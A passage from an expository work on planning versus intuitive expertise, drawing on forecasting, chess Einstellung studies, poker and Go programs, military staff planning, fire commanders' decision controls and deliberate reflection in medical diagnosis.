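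Further information can make the usual rate a poor guide. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A person would see that the usual rate no longer applied. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but wanted someone to count how often they were right when they said a case was different. If they did worse than the formula in those cases, he thought it best to follow the formula.

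A formula also needs a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable information and a future that resembles the past. Recht stresses that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that organisations often fail to update them. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended problems. In the overpass rescue, for example, a formula might estimate the chance that a harness would fail, but a person would still have to think of using a ladder belt.

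None of these formulas involves planning. Burgess's formula added up facts about a prisoner without representing what he might do after release or how he might respond to help finding a job. But a planner can use such a formula to estimate how likely an action is to lead to each outcome.

### What careful forecasting adds

Many forecasts have no ready-made formula, but forecasters can still make their judgments more systematic, as a formula would. The Brier score is one way to measure the benefit. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

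According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Their average Brier score is then

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25,

which is exactly what they would get by answering 50% to every question. Overconfidence has cancelled out everything they knew. If they said 70% instead, their score would improve to 0.21 without any new knowledge of the subject. When weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it did rain 90% of the time, which gives a score of 0.09. They make a forecast every day and learn the result within 24 hours.

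People can forecast political events with some skill over short periods, although Tetlock's 2005 results led Kahneman and Klein to call long-range political forecasting impossible. From 2011, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran a large project in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly within the next year or so, and the organisers scored every answer. Brief training in probability and work in teams both improved accuracy, and some people remained among the best forecasters from one year to the next, which would rarely happen by luck alone.

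The training encouraged people to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine different estimates. Successful forecasters also revised their probabilities often as news came in. These methods take deliberate effort, but most don't involve look-ahead. The tournament also made it easier to learn from experience, because its questions had clear answers and forecasts were scored.

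Combining forecasts works for the same reason that averaging the 29 clinicians did. Goldberg cites a 1967 study by Robert Winkler in which experts predicted the margins of victory in a season of football games. In every case, a combined forecast scored better than the individuals did on average, though combining doesn't help with a mistake that everyone shares.

### Why plans suffer from the same noise

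A planner who can't predict outcomes well has to build on unreliable predictions. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the planner predicts the result of each with 90% reliability, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten predictions hold is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If each step is 95% reliable, a ten-step prediction has a 60% chance of being entirely right. With three steps at 90%, the chance is 73%. These chances can be higher if the steps tend to hold or fail together, for example because they all depend on the same economic conditions. A plan may also succeed even if events don't follow it exactly. But a detailed ten-step prediction will often be wrong somewhere, however convincing each step looks.

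Comparing many plans creates another error. Imagine a publisher choosing between ten manuscripts, each of which would earn £100,000. The publisher's estimates are right on average, but have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of £30,000. The publisher chooses the manuscript with the highest estimate, which on average will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The publisher will therefore expect the book to earn about £146,000, but it will earn £100,000.

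Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It can happen without wishful thinking, because each estimate was fair before the publisher picked the highest. Considering more options makes it worse. When the options are equally good, the expected overestimate is about 0.6 standard deviations with two options and 2.5 with a hundred. If the options differ in value, searching more widely can still find a better one, but the chosen option will tend to fall short of its estimate.

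The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose manuscripts earn £100,000 on average and their true earnings vary with a standard deviation of £30,000. The corrected estimate, in thousands of pounds, is

100 + [30² / (30² + error²)] × (estimate − 100),

where "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A novel in an unfamiliar genre has an estimate of 160 with an error of 60, and a cookbook has an estimate of 140 with an error of 15. After correction the novel is worth 112 and the cookbook 132, so the publisher should choose the cookbook. A planner who skips this step will be drawn to the options it understands least. Long plans are especially exposed, because their estimated value depends on more uncertain steps.

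### Plans that allow for error

Planning is still useful in noisy environments if the plan doesn't depend on one predicted future. A contingency plan includes fallbacks for steps that fail. In the ten-step example, giving each step a fallback that works 90% of the time when the first method fails would raise each step's success rate to 99%, and the chance that all ten succeed from 35% to 90%. The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the first method. At the overpass, the rescue strap had the same faults as the harness, so it was no use as a backup.

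People can use a "premortem", a method Klein developed, to find the points in a plan that need a fallback. A team describes its plan, imagines that the project has been a disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein both see promise in it, partly because people think of more criticisms when they take failure as certain, and partly because doubts tend to go unspoken once an organisation has committed to a plan.

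Splitting a decision into stages also reduces the need for prediction. Suppose a project costs 100, has a 20% chance of bringing in 400 and otherwise brings in nothing. Its expected result is 0.2 × 400 − 100, a loss of 20. Now suppose that a pilot costs 10 and gives an imperfect signal, passing 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The project is good and passes 16% of the time, and is bad and passes another 16%. If the planner goes ahead only after a pass, the expected result is

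0.16 × 400 − 0.32 × 100 − 10 = 22.

A planner who runs a pilot is no better at predicting success at the start, but learns something before spending most of the money. This benefit can disappear if the pilot is slow, expensive or unlike the real project.

Some losses leave no chance to learn or try again, so a plan should also limit the loss from any one decision. Suppose a bet wins 60% of the time, and a win pays as much as the stake. Someone who stakes everything on each of ten bets has the highest possible expected wealth, about six times the starting amount, but a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. If they stake 20% of their current wealth each time, their wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run.

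If the true chance of winning is 55% rather than 60%, staking 20% gives almost no long-run growth, and telling the two rates apart takes about 770 bets. Staking 10% gives growth of about 1.5% per bet if the chance is 60% and about 0.5% if it is 55%. The smaller stake reduces growth by a quarter if the chance is 60%, but it gives positive growth in both cases, so the bettor doesn't need to know which chance is the true one.

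## Unfamiliar situations and opponents who create them

Betting cautiously protects someone who is unsure of the odds, as long as the odds stay the same. When a situation changes, well-tested habits can stop working, and an opponent may change it for that reason.

### One fact, many choices

In the earlier drive-home example, the driver who relied on cached values needed two long evenings to learn what the driver with a map worked out from the news. A map helps even more when many choices depend on the same fact.

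Suppose a courier delivers to twelve addresses across a river, each 20 minutes away by the bridge and 30 by the tunnel. One morning the bridge closes. Driving to the bridge and back wastes 20 minutes, so a courier who tries it first takes 50 minutes to reach an address. If the courier stores a separate estimate for each address and corrects it by a fifth of the error, as the driver did, it takes two trips to the closed bridge to raise the estimate for that route above 30 minutes. The tunnel then looks better, but only for that address. Learning this for all twelve addresses takes 24 such trips and wastes eight hours. A courier who has heard about the closure and uses a map can remove the bridge from it, work out the routes again and avoid all of those trips.

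Psychologists call this kind of change revaluation, and the experiments with rats that had eaten their fill of pellets also relied on it. It is the main formal reason to expect planning to do better than habit when a situation changes. But experts' trained intuition is less rigid than a list of separate estimates. A courier who has learned a general pattern, such as taking the bridge for deliveries across the river, needs only two bad trips to correct it.

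The planner's advantage also depends on the map being right, because a planner can apply a mistaken belief just as widely as a correct one. Suppose the closure sends so much traffic through the tunnel that the trip now takes 60 minutes, while a longer road through the next town takes 45. A courier who updates only the bridge's status will still expect the tunnel trip to take 30 minutes and choose the tunnel for all twelve addresses.

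### A good answer that hides a better one

Chess players know from the rules exactly what each move does, but they can still overlook the best move because a familiar one comes to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five problems about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. More than 80% then used that method on problems that also had a much simpler solution. When only the simpler solution worked, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group who hadn't seen the first five problems.

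Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in 34 chess players of at least candidate master level. They showed each player a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. One solution was a smothered mate, a five-move sequence known to all good players, in which White sacrifices the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. A less familiar solution gave checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter solution then saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate.

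The researchers also gave other experts four positions in which a familiar move was good but another was better. For comparison, weaker players tried all the positions without the familiar solution.

| Players | Familiar solution available? | Found the three-move mate | Found the best move in the four other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
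| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | No | 0% | 47% |

Every player in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who didn't find one gave up after eight or nine seconds on average, about as long as the successful players took. All of them found the three-move mate once the bishop had moved, so they didn't lack the knowledge.

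The familiar solution lowered the experts' success rate to about that of players three standard deviations, or 600 Elo points, weaker who saw a position without it. A player that much weaker would expect to score about 3 points in 100 games against the stronger one. But the experts had the harder position. When the researchers showed the position with both solutions to some players below candidate master level, all of them missed the three-move mate, so the experts still did better than these weaker players on the same problem.

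Stronger players were also better at resisting the familiar move. Some of the strongest players in the second experiment saw the best move at once, so the familiar one couldn't distract them. But in the three positions where this happened, grandmasters and international masters who didn't see the best move at once still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with about a third of cases for candidate masters. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions to the first position, guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, far more than actually did.

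A follow-up experiment recorded where candidate masters looked. They said they were searching for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. After the bishop was moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players who had struggled with the first position took 78 seconds to find the three-move mate, while players who had not seen the first position took 37.

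Recognition guided these players' deliberation. A person can know the rules perfectly, look ahead and still examine the wrong part of the board. But the players who failed had unlimited time and used only a few seconds of it, so more search might have helped. They had already found a forced win and had little reason to suspect a better one. The experiments don't show what they would have found if made to keep looking for ten minutes.

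Experts give up a familiar move more readily when it is a blunder than when it is good but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position, a familiar attack in a corner of the board helped White, but a move elsewhere was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar attack, and they kept looking at that corner to the end. The other nine experts found a better move and gradually shifted their gaze elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar attack was a blunder, and no expert chose it.

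Only one position included a familiar move that was good but not best, so the equal numbers in the two groups may be weak evidence. Still, the contrast fits the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert takes the first action that seems good enough.

### How much skill carries over

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, but struggle when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones. A cook who knows that the flour in a recipe thickens the sauce can replace it with another thickener. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied, if they could experiment without much risk, and if the people around them valued understanding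 as well as speed.

In the courier example, an adaptive expert has a map as well as favourite routes. The idea is hard to test because it is tempting to call people adaptive only after they have coped with a change. The label then explains nothing unless something else about them predicted that they would cope.

The third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues comes close to testing experts in an unfamiliar situation. Twelve specialists in one chess opening first saw a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. All of them solved both. In a third position the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters solved it, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. The grandmasters who succeeded didn't like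 the alternatives either, so they went back and worked out what the knight's new position had changed. The others seem to have learned a new habit of rejecting the plan when the bishop was on that square.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg studied a larger change in 1989 by having bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change affected who led the next round of cards, which is central to how experts plan a hand. The deeper change disrupted the experts more than the novices, while the superficial changes disrupted the novices more. But the experts still played the altered game better than the novices did.

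Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. That is a fair reason not to call the experts inflexible. But for someone whose working conditions have changed, how much of their advantage remains matters more, and the bridge players kept some of theirs.

The same three researchers estimated the loss in 2009 by testing chess players on positions from openings they specialised in and openings they didn't play. Working within their speciality improved players' performance by about one standard deviation of general skill, or 200 Elo points. Players considered more first moves outside their speciality and looked less far ahead along each. A grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening therefore plays worse but still far better than an amateur.

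Chess960, also called freestyle chess, goes further by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. In the final of its first official world championship in 2019, Wesley So beat Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player in ordinary chess, by 13.5 to 2.5. So the order at the top can change considerably, but all four semi-finalists were among the best players of ordinary chess. Match results don't show how much worse each of them played than usual, but researchers could measure this by using an engine to grade the same players' moves in both formats under the same time limits.

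### What an opponent adds

Doctors and fire commanders meet unusual cases mostly by chance, but in a contest, an opponent who knows of a weakness can create them on purpose. Suppose a player mishandles one kind of position that normally arises once in 1,000 games. The weakness hardly matters until the player meets someone who can steer the game towards that position, and then it might decide every game. In computer science terms, experience mainly improves average-case rather than worst-case performance.

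Opponents can also learn a player's habits, and poker shows why any fixed habit is risky. Suppose the pot holds £100 and a player bets another £100, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent can pay £100 to call, and will win £200 if the bet was a bluff. If a fraction b of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent an average of

b × 200 − (1 − b) × 100 = 300b − 100 pounds.

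If one bet in three is a bluff, the opponent gains nothing on average by calling or folding. If half the bets are bluffs, an opponent who always calls earns £50 per call on average. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and the player's best hands win nothing extra. The player therefore has to bluff at the right rate and at unpredictable times.

This makes look-ahead harder than in chess. A chess player can search for the best move in the position on the board, but the value of a bet in poker depends on what the opponent thinks it means, which depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A program that searched only for the best action with the hand it held might bet whenever the hand was strong and check whenever it was weak, and its opponents would soon be able to infer the strength of its hand from its bets. The program therefore has to plan for every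 hand it could be holding and balance its play across them, so that the same action could come from a strong hand or a weak one.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built a program, Libratus, that did this. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before the match it had played against itself to compute a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes. In the later betting rounds, it worked out a finer strategy for the situation it was in, taking into account the exact amount its opponent had bet. A professional who found an odd bet size that the blueprint handled badly could therefore gain little from repeating it. The finer strategy also had to leave the opponent no better off with any hand than the blueprint would have. Overnight, Libratus extended the blueprint to cover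 bet sizes the professionals had been using.

Two years later their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits this result with extending such methods beyond two players. With six players, Pluribus couldn't search to the end of most hands, so it stopped a few actions ahead and assumed that each player might then follow the blueprint or lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that worked against only one of these four ways of continuing would score badly, so the search favoured plans that held up when opponents adapted.

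The matches don't show how much search alone contributed, because both programs also had strong blueprints. Brown later estimated in a talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is a rough comparison for one game by one of the programs' builders, but it suggests a very large effect. The programs benefited from searching for strategies that were hard to exploit, and made little attempt to find a particular opponent's weaknesses.

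### Attacks on Go programs

Go programs show how far search can protect a player whose judgement has a blind spot. KataGo, the strongest downloadable Go program, combines a neural network's quick judgements with a search through possible continuations, as the best chess programs do. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when looking ahead, used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

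Their first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule that limited KataGo's passing stopped this attack completely. Training against the repaired program then produced a more serious attack, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

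The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the improved versions and tried two further defences. They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and separately replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which might not have had the same blind spot. The table gives results from both papers and one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work by the research organisation FAR.AI. It measures search in "visits", roughly the number of positions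 the program examines before each move.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
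| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
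| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped the defender wherever the researchers varied it, but by very different amounts. Against the separately trained attacker, eight times as much search nearly eliminated the losses. Against the original attack, KataGo still lost most games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. The tests at one million and ten million positions used only 50 games each, so KataGo's true loss rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

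A likely reason is that the search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search rarely explores lines where the attacker captures it, and stops in positions that the network wrongly rates as won. Extra search helps only if it reaches a position where the network detects the danger. KataGo's problem resembles that of the candidate masters whose eyes stayed on the smothered mate, although the causes may be different. An attacker can also hide the danger deeper than the search usually goes.

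The defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After the first round of retraining, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined just 32 positions per move. But a new attacker always found another way to win, often with a small fraction of the computing power used for the defence. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, so the programs seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea that a human learns.

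Self-play may help explain why the blind spot survived so much training. If neither side knows how to exploit a mistake, the player who makes it can still win, and training doesn't correct it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found this in the simpler games of Connect Four and Chomp, where programs trained by self-play sometimes won from losing positions because their opponent didn't take advantage.

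The attackers had the unusual advantage of unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A human player who had lost a ring of stones would be wary in the next game, whereas KataGo started each game with the same network. The attack therefore exposes KataGo's failure to learn between games as well as its failure of judgement. In late 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed such attacks among the known weaknesses of superhuman Go programs.

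In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one by more ordinary means. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth roughly 17 or 18 points. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. After losing the first game heavily, Shin changed his approach and tried to protect his lead. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he planned to avoid fights and secure territory in the deciding game, which he won by 11.5 points.

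Knowing that KataGo calculates complicated fights better than any human, Shin chose positions in which that mattered less. This was a milder form of what the attackers did. Because of the handicap and the unequal time limits, the match doesn't show that Shin is as strong as KataGo.

### Planning while the enemy acts

Military commanders have to plan while their opponents keep acting. Under US Army doctrine, a staff should analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, play each one out against likely enemy responses, compare them on set criteria and recommend one. Klein and John Schmitt, a former US Marine officer, argued in the late 1990s that experienced staffs rarely work this way. In their view, staffs tend to settle on one course early and produce the others because the procedure requires them.

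Schmitt and Klein proposed a faster method, the recognitional planning model, which applies the recognition-primed decision model to a whole staff. The commander suggests one course of action from experience, and the staff work out the details and test it in a war game.

In a comparison by Peter Thunholm, a researcher at the Swedish National Defence College, staffs planned about 20% faster with a method of this kind than with the traditional one, and their plans were somewhat bolder and no worse in quality. These results come from a 2004 article by Thunholm, Klein, Schmitt and colleagues, who had developed and promoted the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Judging a plan on paper also can't show how it would fare against an enemy trying to defeat it.

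A 20% gain in speed can still matter. By a common military rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for planning and leave the rest to the units that will carry out the plan. If an attack is 24 hours away, the headquarters gets eight hours. At 1.2 times the usual speed, it would finish in about six hours and 40 minutes, which would give the units another 80 minutes to prepare.

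Both methods involve explicit planning, because both have the staff play out a course of action against the enemy's replies. They differ in how many courses of action the staff play out. Thunholm's result therefore suggests that comparing several complete plans adds little for experienced officers, but it isn't evidence that they could do without look-ahead. Working on a single plan also carries the risk that the chess players ran. If the commander's first idea survives the test, nobody may notice a better one, and the staff may imagine only the enemy responses they are already prepared for. Some armies therefore assign the enemy's part to a separate "red team" that didn't help make the plan and whose job is to defeat it.

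## What happens when professionals are made to plan

Military staffs can go through a required planning procedure just to comply, so requiring one reveals little about whether planning helps. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers teach some people a specific way to deliberate and compare them with similar people who work as usual.

### Three questions before an order

Fire commanders at real incidents tend to go straight from assessing the situation to acting. Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested whether an hour of training could change this. They showed UK commanders, most with years of experience, a film of a car trapped in floodwater and stopped it 11 times to ask what they would do next. One group answered as they had been trained to and explained why. The other group answered using three "decision controls": what the action was meant to achieve, what they expected to happen,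 and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents, including a house fire in which a parent said a child was trapped. In the first experiment, 46 commanders handled three incidents in virtual reality. In the second, ten others handled the same three on a training ground, with real crews but no fire. In the third, 24 others dealt with the house fire in a building the researchers had set alight. The researchers randomly assigned each commander to a type of training.

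In virtual reality, commanders with standard training usually acted straight after assessing the situation, while those with decision-control training usually planned first. On the training ground and at the live fire, decision-control training removed most or all of the bias towards immediate action, but planning didn't clearly become the more common next step. The table gives averages per commander, with standard training first and decision-control training second.

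| Setting | Commanders | Times they mentioned goals | Times they anticipated developments | Seconds to respond to a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, three incidents | 46 | 7.7 / 16.3 | 5.0 / 11.8 | 5.7 / 4.5 |
| Training ground, three incidents | 10 | 9.6 / 24.4 | 3.2 / 4.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 |
| Live fire, one incident | 24 | 4.6 / 8.8 | 0.9 / 4.9 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Anticipating developments can change what a commander does. For example, a commander who foresees that water won't stop a severe fire from spreading may create a fire break instead. The trained groups anticipated more in all three settings, though on the training ground the difference could easily be due to chance.

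None of the differences in speed was statistically significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the controls didn't generally slow commanders down. The evidence for this is weakest at the live fire, where it matters most. Commanders who had learned the controls took 1.2 seconds longer there on average, and with only 24 people, the data are compatible with a true delay of up to about two and a half seconds. The researchers also timed only the responses to unexpected events, such as news that the child was in a different room, and not how long the rescue took.

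Some of the increase in planning may only reflect commanders talking more. The researchers again judged planning from video, and the training had just given one group practice in stating goals and expectations, so some of those commanders may have voiced plans they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That could still be useful, because a crew can't follow a plan it hasn't heard, but it isn't the same as thinking further ahead.

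The experiments didn't measure whether the commanders made better decisions. Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge this and say they have no direct evidence that communication improved either. The simulations also followed soon after the training, so they don't show whether the habit lasts.

UK emergency services still adopted the method quickly. According to Cardiff University, where the two researchers worked, the decision controls entered the joint doctrine of the police, fire and ambulance services in July 2016 and also became part of the national guidance for fire commanders. In 2019, fire services began using a related system to assess command skills. The university says the controls help responders "make more effective decisions when lives are at stake", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

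*Decision-making*, the current guidance from the National Fire Chiefs Council, places the controls between planning and action. It allows that a commander may sometimes move directly from assessment to action, but the commander should still apply the controls beforehand if feasible, or as soon as possible afterwards. It also warns of "decision inertia", in which a commander keeps deliberating about whether to act because every option might have bad consequences. The same process applies in the control rooms that take emergency calls and send out crews.

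Under the controls, a commander examines one action and doesn't have to consider a second option. *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies* (Wilkinson, 2020) analysed video of senior officials handling simulated disasters and found that none of the groups often considered alternatives, although the official model for joint decisions includes a step for identifying options. Most of these exercises took place in 2015 and 2016, too early to show whether adopting the controls made a difference.

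### Telling doctors to slow down

Medical researchers have usually measured whether extra thinking led to the right answer. The simplest way to prompt it is to tell doctors to take more care. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 written cases to second-year residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) at three Canadian medical schools. They asked 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

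The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The groups came from different years and were not randomised, but both took the same national examination and a large difference in ability seems unlikely. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) tested emergency physicians as well as residents, and again telling them to hurry or to be thorough made no difference to accuracy.

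In both of Norman's groups, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than right ones. As with the slow moves of chess professionals, this doesn't mean that thinking caused the errors. Comparing the two instructions is more informative, and suggests that 20 more seconds of undirected thought helps very little. A doctor can easily use that time to reread the same symptoms with the same disease in mind.

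### Making doctors test a diagnosis

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed a procedure that tells doctors what to do with the time. Their paper *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* illustrates it with the case of a 48-year-old man who has had three sudden attacks of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness, all during physical effort.

The doctor reads the case and makes a first diagnosis, say asthma, then lists the findings that support it, such as wheezing and the fact that the attacks passed on their own. Next, the doctor lists the findings that count against it, such as the patient's age when the attacks began and the absence of allergies, and any expected signs of asthma that are missing from the case. The doctor then repeats these steps for another possible disease. In the example Mamede and Schmidt reproduce, a student also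 considered a blood clot in the lungs and chronic lung disease from smoking, and still ranked asthma as the most likely.

This is close to explicit planning, except that the doctor is choosing between explanations rather than actions. The doctor works out what a disease would cause and compares that with the patient's findings, much as a commander works out what an order would lead to.

In one experiment, residents diagnosed some cases as fast as they could and others by deliberate reflection. Reflection made them substantially more accurate on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones. In a later experiment, reflection again helped residents only on complex cases, where their accuracy rose by more than 35%. Medical students in that experiment did better on simple cases when they reflected but worse on complex ones.

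Some simple arithmetic shows how one procedure can have all these effects. The change in accuracy from reflecting is

share wrong at first × share of errors corrected − share right at first × share of right answers spoiled.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents get half of a set of hard cases wrong, and that reflection corrects 30% of the errors and turns 2% of the right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.02, or 14 percentage points. If they get only 5% of easy cases wrong, the same rates leave accuracy almost unchanged, because there are few errors to correct. Now suppose that students get 80% of the hard cases wrong. They don't know the right diseases, so reflection corrects only 2% of their errors, and it turns 20% of their right answers into wrong ones. Their accuracy falls by about 2 points.

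Reflection is especially useful when something has made the wrong disease come to mind. In one study, residents read a Wikipedia page about Legionnaires' disease or Q fever in the morning. In the afternoon they diagnosed patients who had some of the same symptoms but a different illness, and they made more mistakes than residents who hadn't read about the disease. When the misled residents went back over the cases and reflected, their accuracy rose to that of the other residents. Mamede and Schmidt report similar recoveries when a case contained a striking but irrelevant symptom, or when a patient's rude or aggressive behaviour had distracted the doctor.

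The doctors in these studies had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. Reflection led them to reconsider findings they had passed over, just as moving the bishop led the chess players who had fixated on the smothered mate to look at other moves.

The order of the steps matters too. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) reviewed 31 empirical studies and found that reflection helped when doctors used it to check a diagnosis they had already made, especially when they had specific instructions. Other forms of reflection gave contradictory results. In two experiments on reading heart traces, students who listed all the features of a trace before making a diagnosis did no better than students who went by its resemblance to traces they had seen. Students who made a quick diagnosis and then checked it against a list of features did best. Those who listed features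 first noticed more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses.

So the idea came from recognition, and deliberation was then used to test it, as in the recognition-primed decision model. Replacing recognition with analysis from the start didn't help even these beginners.

### How far the medical results go

Most of the favourable studies come from Mamede and Schmidt's own research programme, as they point out, and other researchers have had less success. Ilgen and colleagues tested almost 400 students, residents and senior doctors and found no benefit from a similar method. Mamede and Schmidt reply that participants had to name three likely diagnoses first, which left little room for the clinical findings to suggest a new one. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after they knew the result. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*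 (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with short and long versions of guided reflection in 186 students, and neither version improved accuracy. The students may have known too little for reflection to help.

Seeing the case twice may also account for some of the benefit. Doctors in these experiments typically gave a first diagnosis and then went back to the case to reflect. Mamede and Schmidt cite one study in which simply going through the case again helped as much as the full written procedure.

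*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) systematically reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2016. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, that review and an earlier one both placed deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful methods. But when the latter paper's own experiment taught the procedure to doctors training as GPs, they did no better than a control group on new cases one to three weeks later. *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) found that students who had learned the procedure reasoned more reflectively about later cases, though on the difficult ones they recalled no more of the relevant findings than other students did. Doctors and students seem to find it easier to go through the steps on request than to adopt them as a habit.

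Reflection may do more lasting good by improving recognition. In one experiment, students who reflected on cases of chest pain and jaundice did worse than others on an immediate test, but better on new cases a week later. In another, residents compared diseases that cause jaundice or diarrhoea, focusing on what distinguished them. A week later, a misleading case no longer led them astray. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* contrasts this success with courses on reasoning skills and cognitive bias, which have had little or no effect on diagnosis. Similarly, checklists that remind doctors of possible diseases appear to help, while those that remind them to reason carefully have shown little effect.

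*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) goes further, arguing that errors come from failing to reach the right knowledge, whether the doctor is thinking quickly or slowly. This fits the students' failures on complex cases better than the idea that deliberation fixes intuition's mistakes. The paper's explanation is harder to apply to the residents who corrected their errors by reflecting, since they already had the knowledge and needed a slow procedure to reach it.

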